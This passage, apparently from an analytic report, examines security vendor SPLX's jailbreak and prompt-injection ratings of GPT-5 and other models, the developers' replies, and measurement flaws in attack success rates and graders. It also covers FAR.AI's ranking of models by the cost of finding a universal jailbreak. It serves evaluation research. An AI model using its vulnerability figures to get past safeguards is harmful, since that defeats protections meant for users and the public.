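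In one of the articles, VentureBeat also included the 89% in a table comparing AI companies' security results. It put the number in a row for coding attacks at the first attempt, though SPLX's score came from a mixture of attacks that included off-topic requests and competitor promotion. The same row gave 4.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, so a reader would conclude that GPT-5 was about 19 times as easy to break. VentureBeat did warn in the article that differences in method made direct comparisons difficult.

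### The replies from OpenAI and Microsoft

When CyberScoop asked about SPLX's findings, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had tested GPT-5 with StrongREJECT, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, that measures resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI published the results in GPT-5's system card, its safety report on the model. SC Media described them as similar to those of GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model. The spokesperson added that OpenAI was continually improving its safeguards.

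The system card also describes more than 9,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers and experts, who focused on planning violent attacks, jailbreaks that reliably get past safeguards, prompt injection and biological weapons. An OpenAI spokesperson gave SC Media a figure of about 5,000 hours, which may cover only part of the work. Both figures measure the effort spent on testing, not how well the model performed.

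On the day of the release, Microsoft, which sells access to GPT-5, had reported that its red team tested the GPT-5 reasoning model against attacks such as producing malware and automating fraud, and found one of the strongest safety profiles of any OpenAI model. It also quoted Sarah Bird, its head of product for responsible AI, as saying that GPT-5 performed as well as o3 or better. CyberScoop quoted her but left out the comparison with o3.

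Microsoft and SPLX could both have been right. Microsoft tested the GPT-5 reasoning model and compared it with o3, another reasoning model. SPLX tested a version it did not name and compared it with GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. Microsoft said it was concerned with serious crimes. SPLX's scores also covered whether a chatbot leaked secrets from its system prompt or strayed from its job, so a model could refuse to write malware and still fail one of SPLX's tests by recommending a rival bank.

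The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested every part of the product, including protections outside the model. It looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that work across many different requests, to get past OpenAI's safeguards on biological weapons. OpenAI says that the institute attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them and the institute tried again, and that this continued through GPT-5's release. Microsoft also filters every message that passes through GPT-5 on its cloud service. Such filters can make a product much safer than its model, as OpenAI's content filter may have done for o1 in January. SPLX did not say whether any filter was running when it tested what it called the "raw, unguarded model".

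The StrongREJECT results are harder to reconcile with SPLX's, because both compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o. The conflict is small for harmful content without a system prompt, where SPLX's safety scores of 13.57 for GPT-5 and 20.06 for GPT-4o are roughly in line with "comparable". It is larger with a system prompt, where the safety gap was 37 points for the basic prompt and 46 for the hardened one. A jailbreak benchmark does not measure how well a model follows a bank's instructions, so OpenAI's answer did not rebut those results. SPLX did not publish the prompts and replies needed to check its results.

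Gojsalić explained the disagreement differently. He told CyberScoop that developers compete on abilities such as coding, mathematics and science, which customers want most, and give security less priority. He said OpenAI and Microsoft "probably did a very specific set of tests which are not ...".

He offered no evidence about which tests they had run, and the system card lists jailbreaks and prompt injection, which SPLX's security score also covers. Businesses also have good reason to care about malware and fraud. He had a stronger case on system prompts, since a company that puts a chatbot on its website needs to know whether the model will follow instructions under attack. But SPLX's most quoted result came from a model with no system prompt. In their replies, OpenAI and Microsoft did not address GPT-5's low scores with a system prompt, which mattered more to businesses.

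## The sale to Zscaler and the argument over vendor-run ratings, November 2025 to December 2026

Zscaler announced on 3 November 2025 that it had bought SPLX. Neither company disclosed the price. Zscaler (2025) said the purchase gave it tools for finding the AI systems a company uses, automated red teaming with more than 5,000 attack simulations, Prompt Hardening, and products for blocking attacks and documenting compliance. Its chief executive, Jay Chaudhry, had already called AI security the company's "third big area", according to CRN's *Zscaler Acquires SPLX To Boost AI Security, Governance* (2025).

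Neither Zscaler's announcement of the sale nor SPLX's post to its own readers (SPLX, 2025) mentioned SPLX's public scores for new models. The last known model test under the SPLX name is the DeepSeek-V3.1 post of 22 September, six weeks before Zscaler's announcement. Zscaler kept the comparison tool for paying customers, but it is unclear whether the company has published scores for any 2026 model outside the product.

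Other large security companies were buying similar startups. In *Zscaler Acquires AI Security Company SPLX*, Kovacs counted nine purchases of AI security firms in 2025 up to that point. The buyers included Check Point, CrowdStrike, SentinelOne and Tenable. Several of the startups' competitors also published model ratings, so the questions about SPLX's scores apply to them too.

### What vendor ratings offer

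Vendors publish ratings quickly. SPLX published its GPT-5 scores one day after the model's release, its Grok 4 scores after five days and its GPT-4.1 scores after eight. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, so SPLX gave buyers information that OpenAI had not provided.

Slower evaluators also leave some models without scores. Stanford University runs a set of safety tests called HELM Safety. The Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists the scores as of the day Zscaler announced the purchase. Two of the eight Chinese and American models listed, GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-Max, had no score. SPLX had tested GLM-4.6's predecessor in August.

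A vendor can buy access to a model like any other customer, without the developer's permission. Its sales pay for the testing, so it can afford to test each new release. Its customers want to know whether a chatbot will follow its instructions under attack, a question OpenAI and Microsoft did not answer in their replies about GPT-5.

### Selling the remedy

SPLX had a product to sell whatever the result, since it could recommend Guardrails when Prompt Hardening fell short. This does not show that it skewed any score, but SPLX chose the attacks, prompts, weights and headline, and outsiders could check only the headline.

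Security vendors commonly rate AI models while selling products to secure them. F5, a large network security company, launched two monthly rankings of AI models in February 2026 and promoted its own guardrail and red-teaming products in the same announcement.

Keeping attacks secret makes sense because criminals could use published ones, and developers could train their models to block those exact attacks without making the models safer in general. But SPLX could have published its system prompts, the number of passes and failures, and the variation between repeated runs without revealing any attacks. It could also have shown the attacks to selected outsiders. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, leaves sensitive details out of its public report but offers the full version to governments, developers and established security researchers.

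### When success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often compare attack success rates that measure different things. The team, which works at Microsoft, gives the example of a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival's. The study had collected 392 replies per request with its own method and counted the attack as successful if the best one passed, but collected only one reply with the rival method. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts:

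1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

VentureBeat's comparison of GPT-5 with Claude Opus 4.5 had a similar flaw.

Chouldechova and colleagues also check whether the requests a test treats as forbidden actually are. In one published set of ten political requests, they found only one whose answer would clearly have broken OpenAI's rules. SPLX's business alignment scores without a system prompt have the same weakness.

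Even with identical attacks, the grader can distort a comparison. Large tests rely on software to decide whether each attack worked, and Chouldechova and colleagues show how its errors affect the result:

measured rate = T × a + F × (1 − a)

Here a is the true success rate, T is the share of successful attacks that the grader catches, and F is the share of failed attacks it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose that half the attacks on each of two models succeed, and that the grader grades 80% of each model's replies correctly. If T is 0.90 and F is 0.30 for the first model, its measured success rate is 60%. If T is 0.76 and F is 0.16 for the second, its measured rate is 46%. The second model looks safer only because the grader makes different mistakes on its replies.

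Using the same grader therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison. MLCommons' *Jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper* describes a benchmark that measures how much a model's rate of safe answers falls under attack, using the same graders with and without the attack. The measured drop could still be misleading if attacks change the replies in ways that cause grading errors.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated graders with 6,642 human judgements and reports that, on average, the graders did only slightly better than chance. Some attack methods produced large numbers of replies, and graders wrongly counted some of these as successes. The result understates how well graders do in ordinary tests, because the sample contained only replies that another grader had already marked as harmful. This left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to grade.

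In *When Scanners Lie* (2026), Erez, Hofman and other Fujitsu researchers kept the attacks and replies fixed and changed only the grader. They used Garak, a free tool that does much the same job as SPLX's Probe. In 22 of 25 attack categories, Garak's graders and an AI grader disagreed on more than 5% of replies, and in six categories they disagreed on more than half. The choice of grader could move a reported score by up to 33%.

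Most of Garak's graders apply fixed rules, such as searching for certain phrases, so Probe may be more accurate. But SPLX published no error rate for Probe, and errors as large as Garak's would obscure most of the differences between models in its tables.

### Do the raters agree?

Superagent's *Safety Benchmark for AI* ranked GPT-5 first in late 2025, with 83 points out of 100. Superagent, which also offers to evaluate companies' AI products, put Grok 4 fifth with 79. Among the six models HELM Safety scored, GPT-5 also came first and Grok 4 came last. SPLX's results put GPT-5 ahead of Grok 4 only when the models had no system prompt.

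| Test | GPT-5 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SPLX security, no prompt | 2.26 | 0.30 |
| SPLX safety, no prompt | 13.57 | 0.42 |
| SPLX security, basic prompt | 43.27 | 90.74 |
| SPLX safety, basic prompt | 57.15 | 98.81 |
| Superagent, overall | 83 | 79 |
| HELM Safety, average (out of 1) | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| HarmBench, one of HELM's five tests (out of 1) | 0.98 | 0.40 |

The results with a basic prompt matter most to a business, and no other rater in the table reproduces them. SPLX may have found a real weakness that the others did not test for, or the difference may come from its prompts, the model version it tested or changes in its attacks.

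Superagent's test is the closest to SPLX's, since it sets an AI attacker against an agent doing everyday tasks. But its top ten models are only six points apart. Its score also averages resistance to attack, protection of data and factual accuracy, so a model can make up for weak security by getting facts right. HELM's average similarly includes tests for social bias and needless refusals.

Other vendors define security in ways that are hard to reconcile. Lakera's *GPT-4.1 Risk Report* (2025) counts any departure from the operator's instructions as a failure, so a finance chatbot fails whether it writes a poem about chemistry or explains how to make an explosive. Lakera gave GPT-4.1 a risk score of 71.62 out of 100, where higher is worse.

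Promptfoo's *Grok 4 Security Report* (2025) focuses on harmful content, though some of its 39 categories cover leaks and misuse of the chatbot. Grok 4 passed 28.2% of the tests on average. A model that refuses every dangerous request but discusses any other topic would score well on most of Promptfoo's categories and badly on Lakera's.

F5 publishes one score for resistance to common jailbreaks and prompt injections, and another for resistance to an AI attacker that keeps adapting. The second score depends partly on how ingenious the attacker has to be and whether its failed attempts reveal anything useful. F5 adds more than 10,000 attacks a month, which makes it harder for developers to prepare for the test but also means that a model's score can change even if the model hasn't, as may have happened with GPT-4o in SPLX's tests.

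Some of these reports contain obvious mistakes. Lakera ranks GPT-4.1 fifth in one place and fourth in another. Promptfoo gives Grok 4 pass rates of both 50% and 77% for the same group of security tests. It also lists consistent results on critical tests as a strength, although Grok 4 passed only 11% of the child exploitation tests, which Promptfoo rates as critical. These errors, along with the contradictory figures in SPLX's GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2 posts, suggest that vendors sometimes publish faster by skipping basic checks.

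The raters have also become less independent of developers. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo and promised to keep developing Promptfoo's free testing software. The sale, once complete, would make a company that rates AI models part of one that develops them. F5 acquired its rankings by buying CalypsoAI. Lakera appears to have joined Check Point, since an October 2025 paper by Lakera researchers lists a Check Point contact address.

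### The price of a jailbreak

In July 2026, FAR.AI instead ranked models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable jailbreak. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 techniques, most of them from public sources, into 1,500 attacks. They generated 1,000 of the attacks at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500.

The team wrote 360 requests for help with attacks, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive and computer. A jailbreak first had to work on at least half of eight requests in a field, then on at least half of 24 new ones. The team tried those that passed both rounds on all 72 requests and counted any that worked on at least three quarters as a universal jailbreak for that field.

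| Model | Found at random, of 1,000 | Found by the expert, of 500 | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The last two figures are statistical minimums, because a method that found nothing in 1,000 attempts might still find something later. All the costs assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

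FAR.AI tested each model through its developer's service, including any filters, so its results, like those from SPLX's test of o1, do not isolate the models.

Unlike SPLX, FAR.AI measured its grader's errors. Staff labelled 600 replies by hand, and the automated grader agreed with 89.0% of their labels. It wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted jailbreaks.

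The formula from Chouldechova and colleagues suggests that the undercount could be large. If the grader made errors at the same rate for every attack, an attack that always worked would score about 76%, just above the 75% pass mark. An attack that worked 90% of the time would score about 69% and would not count. In biology, where the grader missed about a third of real successes, even an attack that always worked would usually fall below the pass mark.

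Error rates probably vary between attacks, since ten biology jailbreaks counted against the earlier Grok 4.3. But the fall from ten to none in Grok 4.5 is weak evidence that xAI fixed the problem. Timm and colleagues argue that the grader's errors do not affect the ranking because they are similar across models. The evidence for that similarity is good for Grok and Gemini, where the grader missed 23.0% and 24.7% of successes, but weaker for the Claude and GPT models, which produced few successes to check. Even so, grading errors alone are unlikely to explain the gap between hundreds of jailbreaks and none.

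F5's ranking looks different from FAR.AI's results. In November 2026, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* placed Grok 4.7 third with 93.31 points and Claude Fable 5.1 seventh with 92.30. These are newer versions than the ones FAR.AI tested, and xAI may have strengthened its safeguards since then. The tests also differ in purpose, since FAR.AI looked only for help with extremely dangerous activities, while F5 covers harmful and policy-breaking replies more generally.

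*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls FAR.AI's ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health". FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies and did not check whether the models' dangerous answers were correct. It also did not test whether a chatbot keeps its operator's secrets or stays on topic, so its results cannot replace the kind of test SPLX ran.

Work at the UK's AI Security Institute supports that caution. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported that testers had broken every system they tried, although the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to seven hours within six months. A pass rate might not show that improvement, because a model can count as broken however long the attack takes.

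### Tests by rivals and partners

In August 2025, the month of the GPT-5 test, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following system prompts under pressure, but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The companies were competitors, not neutral judges, but each had a reason to be fair because it knew the other would publish too. The tests did not include GPT-5, so they cannot settle the disagreement over SPLX's scores.

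A vendor can also work with a public body, as Lakera did with the AI Security Institute on *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025). Five of the paper's seven authors worked at Lakera and two at the institute. The team tested 34 models for use in AI agents, which are programs that can take actions such as searching files or running code. They collected 194,331 different attacks from players of an online game and built a benchmark around ten imaginary applications.

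Like SPLX, they tested each application at three levels of protection: a short system prompt, a more detailed prompt, and the short prompt combined with a check by the same model acting as a judge. They ran each attack several times to account for variation in the replies, and released the attacks and the software so others could repeat the test.

One drawback of publishing the attacks is that developers can now train their models on them. But Lakera sells protection, as SPLX did, and its part in the project shows that a company with a commercial interest can contribute to a test that others can check. Bazinska and colleagues found that stronger reasoning made models more secure, while larger models were not generally safer. If that holds for GPT-5, SPLX's result may have depended heavily on which version it tested.
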